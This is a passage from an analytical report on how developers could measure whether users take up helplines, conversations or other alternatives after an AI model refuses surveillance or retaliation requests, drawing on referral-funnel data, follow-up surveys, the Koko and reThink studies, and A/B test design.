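
When a refusal includes a link to a service, a click provides evidence that isn't in the chat log. A user who clicks has reached the third of the six levels of uptake, even if he types nothing more. But he still has to contact the service and benefit from it, and the developer usually can't see whether he does.

### The steps from a link to a helpline

Suppose the husband who wanted to read his wife's messages gets a link from the assistant to a helpline for people worried about how they treat a partner. He may click it, read the helpline's page, call the number, get through to someone and call again the next week. Some users drop out along the way, so the overall rate is the product of the rates at each step. If 1% of users shown the link click it, 20% of those call and half of the calls are answered, 1 user in 1,000 speaks to someone.

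No single organisation sees the whole sequence.

| Step | Who can record it |
|---|---|
| The referral appears | The developer |
| The user clicks | The developer, or the company that supplies the list of helplines |
| The helpline's page loads | The helpline |
| The user calls, texts or starts a chat | The helpline |
| The user comes back | The helpline, if it can recognise him |

ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up, often supplies the list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired it, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (April 2026). It directs users to human support when the developers' systems flag a risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, and its network covers 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

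ThroughLine records anonymous clicks when a developer embeds a ThroughLine widget in its own site or sends users to a search page hosted by ThroughLine. If the developer instead takes the list of helplines as a data feed and builds its own display, ThroughLine collects nothing about the users. ThroughLine's *Privacy & Security* explains that in every case the company learns nothing about the call itself, because the user deals directly with the helpline.

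ThroughLine's *Set up widget analytics* lists six events that the widget can report to the developer: clicks to call, text, chat online, open WhatsApp, visit a helpline's website or reach emergency services. A "click to call" event means that the user tapped the button, but they may have hung up before anyone answered, or even before it rang.

Developers that use the hosted page also get a dashboard, and ThroughLine's *Web app* lists "helpline contacts" among its metrics. Since ThroughLine can't see calls, these must be clicks on contact details. A developer that copied the label into a safety report would be claiming that users had contacted helplines, which nobody had measured.

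Clicks also can't show whether someone made contact on a later visit. Find Helpline's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers ThroughLine's public directory, rules out tracking cookies and any tracking of users across sessions. If the husband looks at a helpline on Monday and comes back to call it on Thursday, the directory can't connect the two visits. This protects people in danger, but it also makes it impossible to count from the directory's data how many people needed a few days before calling.

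OpenAI has a similarly limited view. *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says that the company doesn't monitor conversations with helplines and that helpline counsellors can't see a user's account. ChatGPT offers the helplines when OpenAI's systems detect signs of mental or emotional distress. A calmly worded request for help getting into a wife's phone might not trigger the offer, leaving the user with no link to click.

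The receiving website can sometimes tell that a visitor came from a chatbot. Similarweb, a web traffic analytics company, estimated that chatbots sent just over 1 million visits to the top 100 mental health sites in July 2025, up from about 230,700 a year earlier. But the number of times chatbots showed links to those sites is unknown, so the estimate can't be converted into a click-through rate.

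Even a helpline's count of contacts overstates the number of conversations. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline received 928,892 calls, chats and texts in 2023 and answered 461,278 of them, just under half, according to The Hotline's *2023 Impact Report* (2024). Some people presumably tried several times before they got through, so the share of people who never reached anyone is probably smaller than the share of contacts that went unanswered.

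### The reThink chatbot on Pornhub

The best-documented case of people seeing a message and then calling a helpline concerns a different problem, people searching for sexual images of children. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied a warning and a chatbot on the UK version of Pornhub. From February 2021, anyone who searched there for a term associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning page that directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service run by the child protection charity Lucy Faithfull Foundation.

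In March 2022 the Internet Watch Foundation, another charity, added a chatbot to the page. The chatbot invited users to find out about Stop It Now and could give them its phone number, live chat hours and website. All its replies were pre-written, and about 80% of the people who used it pressed buttons instead of typing. The evaluation covered the chatbot until August 2023.

| Step | Count | Share of displays | Share of the step before |
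|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot appeared | about 2.77 million | – | – |
| The user asked for information about services | 1,656 | 0.060% (1 in 1,700) | 0.060% |
| The user clicked through to the Stop It Now website | 490 | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) | 30% |
| Someone contacted the helpline | about 68 | 0.0025% (1 in 41,000) | 14% |

The biggest drop-off is at the first step, where 99.94% of displays led to no request for information. Almost a third of the people who did request information went on to the website.

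The last two counts include repeat visits and contacts by the same people. The 490 visits came from 428 users and the 68 contacts from 46 people, so the chatbot appeared about 60,000 times for each person known to have got in touch. The evaluators' slides, *reThink Chatbot* by Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, give the right numbers early on, but their closing summary lists 490 users and 68 callers, which overstates the number of callers by almost half.

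The 14% isn't a true conversion rate, because some of the people who called may not have clicked. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation found the 68 contacts by searching staff notes for callers who mentioned a chatbot or a message on Pornhub. Some had taken the number from the warning page, and a few said they had seen a chatbot or warning on Facebook or 4chan. Anyone who called because of the chatbot but didn't mention it is missing from the count.

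Total helpline traffic also couldn't show whether the referrals led people to contact the helpline. Stop It Now handled about 920 calls, emails and chats a month, and that number typically varied by more than 100 from month to month. The identified contacts, about four a month, were too few to detect against that variation. Traffic rose during the project, but it had already been rising for years.

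### Problems with the counts

The three partners each held part of the data, and their numbers conflict. The Internet Watch Foundation, which ran the chatbot, reported 2,768,206 sessions. Google Analytics data from Aylo, Pornhub's owner, showed 2,192,096 for the same period. Aylo's own export showed 2,787,094 displays in just 12 of those months. The evaluation's headline uses the high figure, but its total of 4,400,960 warnings since the project began adds up only with the low one.

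Using the low figure, the share of displays that led to a request for information rises from 0.060% to 0.076%, which is still tiny. The number of clicks is also uncertain, since one passage of the evaluation gives 685 web referrals instead of 490 without explaining the difference.

A larger problem is that nobody knows how many people saw the chatbot. Aylo recorded sessions, and a session lasted as long as a browser kept its tracking cookie, which could be minutes or months. Someone who cleared cookies, opened a private window or switched to a phone was counted again. If the average person saw the chatbot ten times, the 2.77 million displays would have reached 277,000 people, and about 1 in 6,000 of them would have contacted the helpline instead of 1 in 60,000.

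Repeat visitors may also explain why referrals fell over time. Requests for information dropped faster than displays of the message did, and the message's impact weakened most clearly after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suggest people who had already seen the message paid less attention to it. A developer who measured clicks only in the month after launching a new referral would probably overestimate its long-run click rate.

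The same intervention looks like a success when measured by whether users stopped after a warning. Between May 2022 and April 2023, 2,178,513 sessions triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of them triggered only one. The evaluation calls these the "desist" group because no later search in the session used a listed term. If most of these users did give up, giving up was far more common than taking up the alternative, and a click-through rate would have left out nearly all of it.

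The 82% doesn't show that the warning stopped them, though. No data were available from before the warning, so we can't know how many sessions would have contained only one such search anyway. People who typed a listed term by accident would count as desisting. So would people who moved to another website, a possibility Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge.

Changes in search volume are somewhat better evidence. In July 2021, when only the warning was in place, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The share was 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when Aylo had switched the chatbot off for about four weeks. This is consistent with the chatbot deterring people who never clicked its buttons. But the warning text had also changed in May and June 2023, so the last comparison can't isolate the chatbot's effect, and the share might have fallen between 2021 and 2022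 even without the chatbot.

### Help that clicks miss

*Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024), the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's own account, acknowledges "strong attrition" but argues that clicks and calls capture only the people who were ready to seek help at that moment, and that others may stop by themselves or get in touch later. This is plausible and matches what the charity has seen in its other campaigns, but no one has counted these people, and the charity has an interest in the answer.

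A user can easily take up a referral without clicking on it. The husband might see the number on his laptop and dial it on his phone, or remember the helpline's name and search for it a week later. He might avoid the link because his wife uses the same computer. Or he might decide to talk to his brother instead of a stranger on a helpline. The referral would have worked in all of these cases, but the click-through rate would be zero.

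The reThink figures show that tracking only a chatbot's link can miss most of the visits that a site's warnings produce. The charity built separate landing pages to track people arriving from Aylo's websites. According to Smith, only about 20% of those referrals came from the chatbot, and the rest came from static warnings on Aylo's sites.

### Clicks that aren't uptake

Some people click out of curiosity or by accident. Others are victims whose questions the assistant mistook for surveillance requests. It is good if these victims find a helpline, but their clicks don't mean that anyone gave up spying.

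Calls have the same weakness. Scanlan and colleagues found in the helpline's notes that some callers wanted to change their behaviour, but others were terrified that the police were coming. Some treated the line as technical support and got angry when staff couldn't remove the warning so that they could carry on. A few only wanted to waste the staff's time. All of them had contacted the service, which is the fourth level of uptake.

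Smith describes one caller, Alex, who contacted the helpline twice in 2022 after seeing a warning on Pornhub. He said he had only been looking for legal pornography and suspected that a phrase implying a lack of consent had triggered the warning. Staff suggested limits on his internet use, sent him to his doctor about his anxiety and explained why such terms trigger warnings. He said he had stopped watching pornography after the first warning and was going to tell his wife. He seems to have benefited, but he may never have been looking for the images the warning was about.

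The two kinds of error can cancel out, so the click-through rate can be close to the true rate of uptake by coincidence. Suppose 10,000 users see a refusal with a helpline link and 60 click on it. Fifteen of them clicked by accident or out of curiosity, and 20 are victims. The other 25 had wanted to spy on someone, and 10 of them contact the helpline. Another 40 would-be spies contact it without clicking. The click-through rate is 0.6%, and the share of users who wanted to spy and then sought help is 0.5%, but only 10 people are counted in both figures.

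Now suppose the developer makes the button bigger, and accidental and curious clicks double from 15 to 30. The click-through rate rises by a quarter, from 0.6% to 0.75%, even though the same people seek help. Design changes can therefore make clicks misleading even as a measure of change over time.

### How much carries over to surveillance and retaliation requests

The reThink rates are a poor guide to how often a jealous husband would click on a helpline link. The people on Pornhub were looking for pornography and got a scripted chatbot whose only information about them was their search terms. An AI assistant may have been talking to the husband for an hour and can explain why a particular service fits his situation, which might make him more likely to click.

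There are also reasons to expect fewer clicks. Someone who searches for child sexual abuse material usually knows that it is illegal, and fear of the police drove some of the calls to Stop It Now. Many people who check a partner's phone don't think they are doing anything seriously wrong, and they may see a helpline for abusers as an insult or as meant for somebody else. Click-through rates also vary a great deal among warnings about child sexual abuse material. A study of warnings on Google Search found a rate of 0.73%, about 40 times reThink's.

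The most important difference is that many of the alternatives an assistant offers for these requests, such as help with a conversation or an unsent letter, involve no link. A developer that judged its refusals by click-through rate would score these replies zero. Over time, that would push it towards replies that end with a phone number, even for people who would have been better off with help starting a difficult conversation.

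The reThink evaluation is more useful for showing the problems with measuring referrals. A developer studying its own referrals would also lose most users at the first step, struggle to count people rather than sessions, and depend on a helpline to learn what happened after the click. Scanlan and colleagues point out that an integrated system could follow a user from start to finish, but would raise far greater privacy concerns.

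### Helplines for people worried about their own behaviour

A referral can only work if a suitable service exists. Most domestic violence helplines are for victims, but a few take calls from people worried about their own behaviour. In the UK, the charity Respect runs the Respect Phoneline for people who abuse their partners and for those supporting them. A Call for Change, which started in Massachusetts in 2021, does similar work and takes calls from anywhere in the United States.

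ThroughLine's public directory lists both services (Find Helpline, *Respect Phoneline*; Find Helpline, *A Call for Change Helpline*), so an assistant that used the directory could refer a user who wants to spy on someone to either one. But ThroughLine sorts its helplines by topic, and a click total for "Abuse & domestic violence" would count a man who is afraid of what he might do to his girlfriend together with a woman who is afraid of her boyfriend. Developers would need click counts for each helpline to tell them apart, and even those would include clicks from relatives and professionals.

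Few published figures show who uses these services. Respect says that demand for the Phoneline rose by 97% in 2020–21, with calls up 68%, emails up 77% and webchats up 349%, but its summary doesn't include absolute numbers or how people had heard of the service. Lockdowns were in force for much of that year, so the growth is weak evidence about referrals. When it announced its 2024–25 results, Respect reported 36,734 calls to its separate line for male victims. In the same passage, it said only that its helplines continued to support perpetrators who wanted to change, without giving a number.

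A Call For Change (2024) reports that its helpline received over 800 calls in its first three years, including 379 in 2023. That year, 38% of callers were people using abusive behaviour and 49% were community members who wanted to interrupt abuse. Calls lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and 15–20% came from people who had called before, which is some evidence of continued use. YES! Magazine's *A Violence-Prevention Helpline for Those Who Want to Change* reports about 1,000 calls a year, half of them from outside Massachusetts. Either the helpline grew quickly or the two sources count calls differently.

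Neither source reports how callers found the number. The helpline also routes calls through an operator so that the staff who take them can't tell who is calling or from where. Many callers are afraid that someone will report them to the police, and they might not call without this protection. But it also prevents the helpline from matching a call to a click unless the caller mentions the chatbot.

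The line received only 379 calls in a year, though, so even a modest number of referrals would stand out. If a developer began to recommend it and 10 more people called each month, its traffic would rise by almost a third, whereas the same 10 calls would be too few to notice among the Hotline's 900,000 contacts. Small helplines are therefore good places to look for an effect, as long as nothing else, such as a local publicity campaign, changes at the same time.

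Helpline opening hours limit what click and contact data can show. The reThink chatbot was busiest at 10 p.m., but the Stop It Now helpline closed at 9 p.m. from Monday to Thursday and at 5 p.m. on Fridays, and didn't open at weekends. Under the timetable Respect announced for mid-2025, its Phoneline is open from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, with an hour of webchat beforehand. A man who finds suspicious messages on a Saturday night and clicks the link would find the line closed, so he would count as a click but not as a contact. By Monday morning he may have calmed down or installed the spyware.

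Helplines could fill the gap most simply by asking callers how they heard of the service and publishing the totals. Stop It Now's notes show that some callers will volunteer this, and an answer such as "a chatbot told me" does not identify anyone.

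## What can be learned by asking users later?

A helpline can question only the people who call it. To find out what other users did after a refusal, researchers have to ask them. Users can report things that chat logs and click counts don't record, such as whether a man who was refused help reading his wife's messages later talked to her or got that help from another chatbot. But users have to reply honestly, and people who wanted to spy on someone have good reasons to ignore the questions or lie.

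### Five ways to ask

| Design | When it asks | What it reaches that a log can't | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in in the same chat | When the user next opens the chat | Whether he had the conversation and how it went | Misses users who don't come back |
| Prompt | Hours later | Calls and other first steps, while he still remembers them | Too early for slower steps |
| Survey | Weeks later | What he did in life, and help he got elsewhere | Many people don't answer |
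| Interview | Any time afterwards | Why he accepted or rejected the alternative | Few people, who volunteered |
| Consenting panel | Repeatedly | Whether behaviour in the chat predicts later behaviour | People who know researchers can read their chats may hold back |

A check-in is the easiest design to run, but it also works as a reminder. A husband who has been putting off the talk the assistant suggested may finally have it because the assistant asked about it. That may be good for him, but the measured rate of uptake would probably be higher than the rate among users who never get a check-in.

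How long to wait before asking users depends on the alternative the assistant suggested. The woman who wrote to her ex is supposed to leave the letter until the next evening, so asking her two days later would be about right. A first counselling session could be a month away, so a survey after two days would count someone on a waiting list as not having taken up the referral.

In a panel, users agree in advance to let researchers connect their survey answers to their chat logs. The logs record what the assistant suggested, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories of it. *Tailored to you* (2026) is a recent example of research that follows users over time, in this case to study how personalising a model affects them. A panel on surveillance and retaliation requests would need to be large. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a true exposure, 10,000 people who each have 100 conversations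 would produce about 100 cases, and fewer if they took such requests to an assistant outside the study.

### Whether people follow advice they asked for

The largest follow-up study discussed here is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their topic, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight conditions covered the chosen topic and varied whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether the model saw personal details about the participant. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest.

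The researchers raised the hourly pay from £12 to £18 for a second session two to three weeks later, and about 95% of participants came back. In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the people who had only talked about hobbies.

GPT-4o made suggestions in the control group's hobby chats too, and people may well have followed some of them. But a control rate near 60% also suggests that participants said yes fairly easily. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore a better guide than the headline 75.6% to what the personal conversations added.

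The share of people who reported following the advice was 77.7% when the model had personal details and 73.6% when it didn't. Neither of the other two instructions had a clear effect. By topic, the rate was 70.5% for relationships, 73.0% for health and 64.8% for careers. All three are below the overall 75.6%, so the researchers probably calculated them on a different base. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

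Following the advice left people no better off than chatting about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, this score had changed slightly less favourably in the advice groups than in the hobby group, which served as the control. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Those who followed advice in either group may simply have been readier to make changes. A developer who found that many users took up its redirections therefore couldn't assume that those users had benefited, and could learn nothing about the partner's well-being from theirs.

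Because the researchers had both the chats and the survey answers, they could test whether behaviour in the conversation predicted behaviour afterwards. They found no clear relationship between following the advice and engagement, which they measured by combining the number of messages a participant sent with the number of questions and objections. Participants' stated intentions strongly predicted whether they followed the advice. This is a further reason not to take a long exchange as a sign that the user will act on the alternative, although the engagement measure didn't record whether participants had worked on a script or a letter.

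### Why a redirected user is different

Anthropic cites the UK study as evidence that people are very likely to adopt AI guidance, whether the stakes are low or high. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of redirected users will act on the alternative, because the study's participants had chosen their topic and the advice served the purpose they came with. The husband wanted his wife's messages, and talking to her serves a different purpose. It might also end his marriage, and the suggestion comes from an assistant that has just refused his request.

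Since intention was such a strong predictor, people with little intention of following the advice should follow it much less often. The quality of the explanation may also matter. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly, and a one-line refusal with a stock suggestion includes almost no justification.

People often don't follow up on referrals, even when they went looking for help. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) cites a 2007 study by Gould and colleagues of suicidal callers to crisis hotlines who had received a new referral to a mental health service. Two to four weeks later, 35% had made or kept an appointment. These callers had sought help and spoken to a person, so jealous users who asked a chatbot for something else would probably be no more likely to follow up on its referral.

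### The Koko trial

An older trial is closer to a redirection because its participants hadn't asked for a referral. On the app Koko, users posted about stressful situations and other users helped them see the problem differently. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, studied people who signed up in August and September 2017. Software, with human moderators handling uncertain cases, flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, mostly suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

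All 1,580 users saw a list of crisis services. The 805 users in the control group then carried on as usual. The app asked the 775 in the treatment group how likely they were to try the services. Those who said they weren't very likely to could pick from a menu of common worries and read a short reply to each. Someone afraid that a helpline would call the police, for example, read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

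Five hours later, an automated message asked, "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" 652 people (41.3%) answered, and half of them started the survey more than 11 hours after seeing the list.

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Reported using a service, share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Reported using a service, share of everyone in the group | 16.1% | 20.5% |

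Among people who answered, the extra messages raised reported use by 9 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms. The last row counts everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service, so the rates fall by more than half.

In the treatment group, stated intention also predicted later reported use. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services. Of these, 69.0% later reported doing so, compared with 43.3% of the others.

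A yes is harder to interpret, because someone who tapped a link and closed the page could honestly say they had tried a resource. In both groups, the results identify no particular service for more than 40% of the people who said yes. About a third of the flagged users had told the app that they weren't in crisis or had been posting about someone else, yet at follow-up they reported using crisis services about as often as everyone else (40.7% versus 47.8%). Jaroszewski and colleagues infer that some of the denials were untrue, but the same numbers would appear if some people had said yes without contacting anyone.

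There are two more reasons to be cautious about the trial. Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko, a for-profit company. The statistical analysis plan, which Jaroszewski (2018) filed under the same title, is dated almost 11 months after recruitment ended, so readers can't tell from it whether the team chose its analysis before seeing the data.

In a later study of a similar tool, by contrast, nobody reported using a crisis service. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, spent two weeks following 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts. The tool appeared 221 times, and participants opened and answered it 87% of the time. They completed 86% of the follow-up surveys, which arrived an hour later. Their most common reasons for not using a crisis service were that they didn't think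 it would help (46% of surveys) and that they had handled the problem themselves (42%).

An hour may have been too short, since in a separate daily survey three participants reported using some kind of crisis resource that day, and one of them had called a crisis line. The participants may also have been more sceptical than Koko's users. The 25 who had called a crisis line before the study rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5 on average. Still, reported uptake was nearly 50% with one tool and zero with a very similar one, so neither figure can serve as an estimate for users who wanted to track a girlfriend.

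### What users say about being refused

*Beyond the Single Turn*, a 2026 study of refusals in mental health support, asked people what happened after an assistant declined. In August 2025, the researchers surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals.

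One of the six had wanted help during an online conflict, which is about the closest case to a retaliation request in this literature. This person felt "kind of betrayed" when the assistant declined. They later came to see it as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. The user had accepted the refusal but, as far as the interview shows, had not taken up any alternative.

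Another user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and a coder reading his log that day would have recorded only an argument. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT had been right and wished he had listened sooner. He added that he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

A third user switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her requests, and found that Gemini "could guide me somehow". She had been asking about spiritual practices, so no one was at risk. But a single interview question revealed a switch that ChatGPT's logs would not show.

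Interviews can also explain why a referral fails. One woman avoids the US crisis line 988 because it checked her location during an earlier contact, and she worries that a call could bring the police to her home. A developer who saw only that she hadn't clicked might enlarge the referral button, which would address neither concern.

People may also judge a refusal differently later. The survey asked participants to rate the effects of refusals in written scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Ratings averaged 3.49 (slightly harmful) for effects within hours and 4.07 (roughly neutral) for effects over days or longer. Participants were guessing about other people's cases, but their ratings fit the accounts of users who later changed their minds, and they suggest that a rating taken straight after a refusal will be too negative.

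Some participants proposed that assistants should check in after a refusal. One professional imagined an assistant that gives the user a list of services, later asks which ones they called, and suggests calling now if they haven't called any. She thought this could work because people don't like to disappoint someone they have a relationship with. The same feeling would lead some users to claim a call they never made, so a check-in could encourage uptake without measuring it accurately. Another professional suggested that users could leave a phone number for a person to call back. Users would find it harder to lie to a caller, but the calls would cost much more.

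The interviews covered only six users, all volunteers, so they can show that late acceptance and switching happen but not how often. Anthropic may be able to ask many more people through Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses Claude to conduct interviews. The company has proposed using it to follow up on personal guidance and already runs a monthly economic survey through it.

That plan covers people who received guidance. Extending it to people Claude had refused would be harder, since they would be explaining themselves to the same model that turned them down. Some might use the interview to reopen the argument, though others might find it easier to be frank with a machine than with a researcher.

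### People who don't answer

Suppose a developer invites 1,000 people who saw a refusal with a redirection to take a survey. Of the 200 who answer, 120 (60%) say they took up the alternative. If none of the other 800 took it up, the true rate is 12% (120 of 1,000), and if all of them did, it is 92% (920 of 1,000).

More generally, if a share *r* of the people invited respond and a share *q* of the respondents report uptake, the true rate lies between

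*rq* and *rq* + (1 − *r*).

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *r*, the share who didn't answer. Inviting more people at the same response rate doesn't narrow it. With 10,000 invitations and 2,000 answers, the range is still 12% to 92%. The usual margin of error leaves out this uncertainty. For 200 respondents, the 95% interval around 60% is about 53% to 67%, but it accounts only for chance in who was sampled and is valid only if the people who didn't answer are like those who did.

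The same calculation gives a narrow range for the UK study and a wide one for the Koko trial, the two main studies. In the UK study, 95% of participants returned, so the reported rate of 75.6% could have been anywhere from about 72% to 77% if everyone had answered. In the Koko trial, the rate could have been between 21% and 79% in the treatment group and between 16% and 76% in the control group. The trial's result therefore depends on the assumption that not answering meant much the same thing in both groups. That is plausible, because the response rates were almost equal and the respondents in the two groups had similar levels of risk. Across both groups, though, the people who didn't answer were slightly more likely to be at high risk (50.6%, against 45.8% of those who did).

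Extremes such as 12% and 92% are unlikely, but it isn't clear where between them the true figure would lie. A user who had a good talk with his wife may be glad to report it, which would make 60% too high. He may also want to forget the episode and delete the survey invitation. People who were so annoyed by the refusal that they closed their accounts will never see the invitation.

Researchers often weight the answers so that respondents match everyone invited on characteristics such as age or past usage. This corrects only for differences the researchers can observe, which do not include whether someone went on to spy.

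A better remedy is to follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Suppose the developer picks 100 of the 800, offers them a decent payment, and gets 80 answers, of which 16 report uptake. Uptake among these 100 is then between 16% and 36%, depending on the 20 who still didn't respond. Applying that to all 800 narrows the range for the overall rate from 80 points to 16, between about 25% and 41%, before allowing for sampling error.

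### People who won't admit it

A high response rate doesn't help if people lie. Luettgau et al. and Jaroszewski et al. both warn that participants may have given the answer that made them look good. In those studies, participants were mainly tempted to say they had taken a helpful step. A user who asked for help with spyware also has a stronger temptation to hide what he did next.

If 60 of 200 respondents went on to monitor their partner but only 20 admit it, 90% will appear to have refrained when only 70% did. A husband who used the suggested script to talk to his partner and also installed a monitoring app would report the talk and leave out the app.

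Fear of consequences makes this worse. Coppersmith and colleagues describe the same problem in suicide research, where participants who know that a worrying answer will prompt a phone call may play down their thoughts or stop responding. They found little sign of it in their study. Participants rated their comfort with answering honestly at 4.3 out of 5, and reported suicidal intent didn't fall over the two weeks. But the participants used anonymous accounts, and the consent form told them that nobody was monitoring their answers in real time. Only 44 of the 74 answered the question about honesty, and those 44 had completed more of the earlier surveys than the others. A developer asking an account holder about a request to read his wife's messages would find it much harder to promise anonymity, and his wife might see the survey.

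Indirect questioning can make an admission safer. In one version of the randomised response method, the user privately rolls a die before answering whether he has looked through his partner's phone since the refusal. If he rolls a 1, he answers yes whatever the truth is. If he rolls a 6, he answers no. On any other number he answers truthfully. Nobody can tell what an individual yes means, but the overall rate can be recovered. If *π* is the true share who looked and *λ* the share who answer yes,

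*λ* = 1/6 + (4/6) × *π*.

If 30% say yes, an estimated 20% looked. The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 respondents, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 30%, and the survey would need about three times as many people to be as precise as a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

A list experiment does not need a die. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus "I looked through my partner's phone". If the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, the estimate is again 20%. This method is easier to explain but much less precise. If the counts vary by about one statement between people, it would take around 5,000 respondents to match the precision of 200 honest answers to a direct question.

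Both methods depend on users trusting them and following the instructions. The user needs a physical die, because a die on the developer's website won't reassure anyone who suspects that the site records the roll. Some people who roll a 1 will refuse to say yes to something they didn't do or don't want to be associated with, and this lowers the estimate. Neither method corrects for people who ignored the survey or who have convinced themselves that a quick look at someone's phone didn't count.

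The protection also prevents researchers from usefully linking an individual's answer to his log. They can't find out whether the husband who revised his opening sentence nine times stayed off his wife's phone. They can only compare groups, such as users who worked on the alternative and users who left at once. If 20% of the first group and 30% of the second went on to spy, the die method would need about 780 respondents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a response rate of 20%, that means inviting about 7,800 people in total.

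## Can experiments show which style of refusal works better?

A developer could test whether the style of a refusal changes what users do next by running an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their behavior. Logs, clicks and surveys describe what users did after a refusal, but they don't show whether they would have acted differently after another reply. No published A/B test appears to have compared styles of refusal for surveillance or retaliation requests. The nearest evidence comes from ratings of chatbot refusals, a redesigned warning on Google Search, and a prompt that Twitter showed to people about to post something offensive.

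### How the test would run

For the husband who asks how to read his wife's messages, a developer could compare five replies.

| Version | What the assistant writes | What uptake would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | It can't help with reading her messages | None, since the reply offers nothing |
| Explanation | The same, and that she hasn't agreed to it | None |
| Offered alternative | The same, and that it could help him talk to her | He replies and works on what to say |
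| Alternative carried out | The same, followed by a suggested opening sentence | He revises the sentence or uses it |
| Referral | The same, with a link to a helpline | He clicks or calls |

The system should decide whether to decline a request before it picks which version of the refusal to send. If using one version also made the system decline more requests, that version's group would include milder cases, and the groups would differ even before users read the replies.

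Each user should stay on one version throughout the experiment. If the version changed from message to message, a husband who asked three times might get a flat refusal, then an explanation, then an offer of an alternative, and nobody could tell which one influenced him. Even then, someone with two accounts may see both versions, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

No single measure of uptake works for all five replies. A flat refusal offers no alternative, so it always scores zero, and only the referral can produce a click. To compare all five, the developer needs an outcome that any user can have, such as asking again for the same thing within a week, in any chat. The developer could also survey everyone two weeks later, using the same questions. Clicks and work in the chat are better suited to comparing two wordings of the same offer.

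The developer should also choose the main outcome before seeing the data. If two versions are equally good and the developer checks ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. A plan filed after recruitment has ended, as in the Koko trial, can't show that the main outcome was chosen before anyone saw the data.

### Why the analysis has to include everyone assigned

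A harsher refusal can look better simply because it drives away reluctant users. Even with random assignment, ignoring the users who left can make two equally effective versions appear to differ. Suppose two versions offer the same alternative, help with a conversation, one in a single sentence and the other after a long explanation. In each group, 200 of the 1,000 users would work on the alternative whatever the wording.

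| | Short offer | Offer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stayed in the chat | 400 | 800 |
| Worked on the alternative | 200 | 200 |
| Share of those who stayed | 50% | 25% |
| Share of everyone assigned | 20% | 20% |

Another 400 people stayed to argue with the explanation. An analyst who looked only at users still in the chat would conclude that explaining a refusal halves uptake, when the explanation had no effect on uptake. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by analysing all patients, including those who drop out, in the groups they were assigned to.

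### What people think of different refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared styles of refusal. Its 480 American participants each rated eight replies, giving 3,840 ratings. For each reply, participants were given a question to ask and a harmless or harmful motive to imagine. One question was how to recover deleted messages from a phone. In the harmless version, the participant was helping a relative who had lost family photos and messages. In the harmful version, they wanted to expose private conversations from someone else's phone, which combines surveillance with retaliation.

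There were five kinds of reply: full compliance, a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection, and partial compliance. Partial compliance meant a vague, general answer with no mention that anything was missing. The table shows how much each of the other four kinds raised or lowered ratings on seven-point scales, compared with full compliance. The figures for harmful motives are sums of two coefficients from a separate regression.

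| Reply | Satisfaction, all motives | Satisfaction, harmful motive | Frustration, all motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −3.75 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with reasons | −2.68 | −3.01 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −3.27 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −2.05 | +1.11 |

Participants liked partial compliance best among the refusals, but they liked full compliance more, even when they imagined a harmful motive. When the imagined motive was harmful, redirection scored slightly lower than giving reasons and only half a point higher than a flat refusal.

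These ratings measure how people perceive a reply and are a poor guide to uptake. The most popular refusal offers no alternative. A general answer about how message recovery works might even prompt the husband to look for the details. The redirections offered only related information on a safer topic, not help with a painful conversation. Participants also couldn't write back, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether they stayed in their roles.

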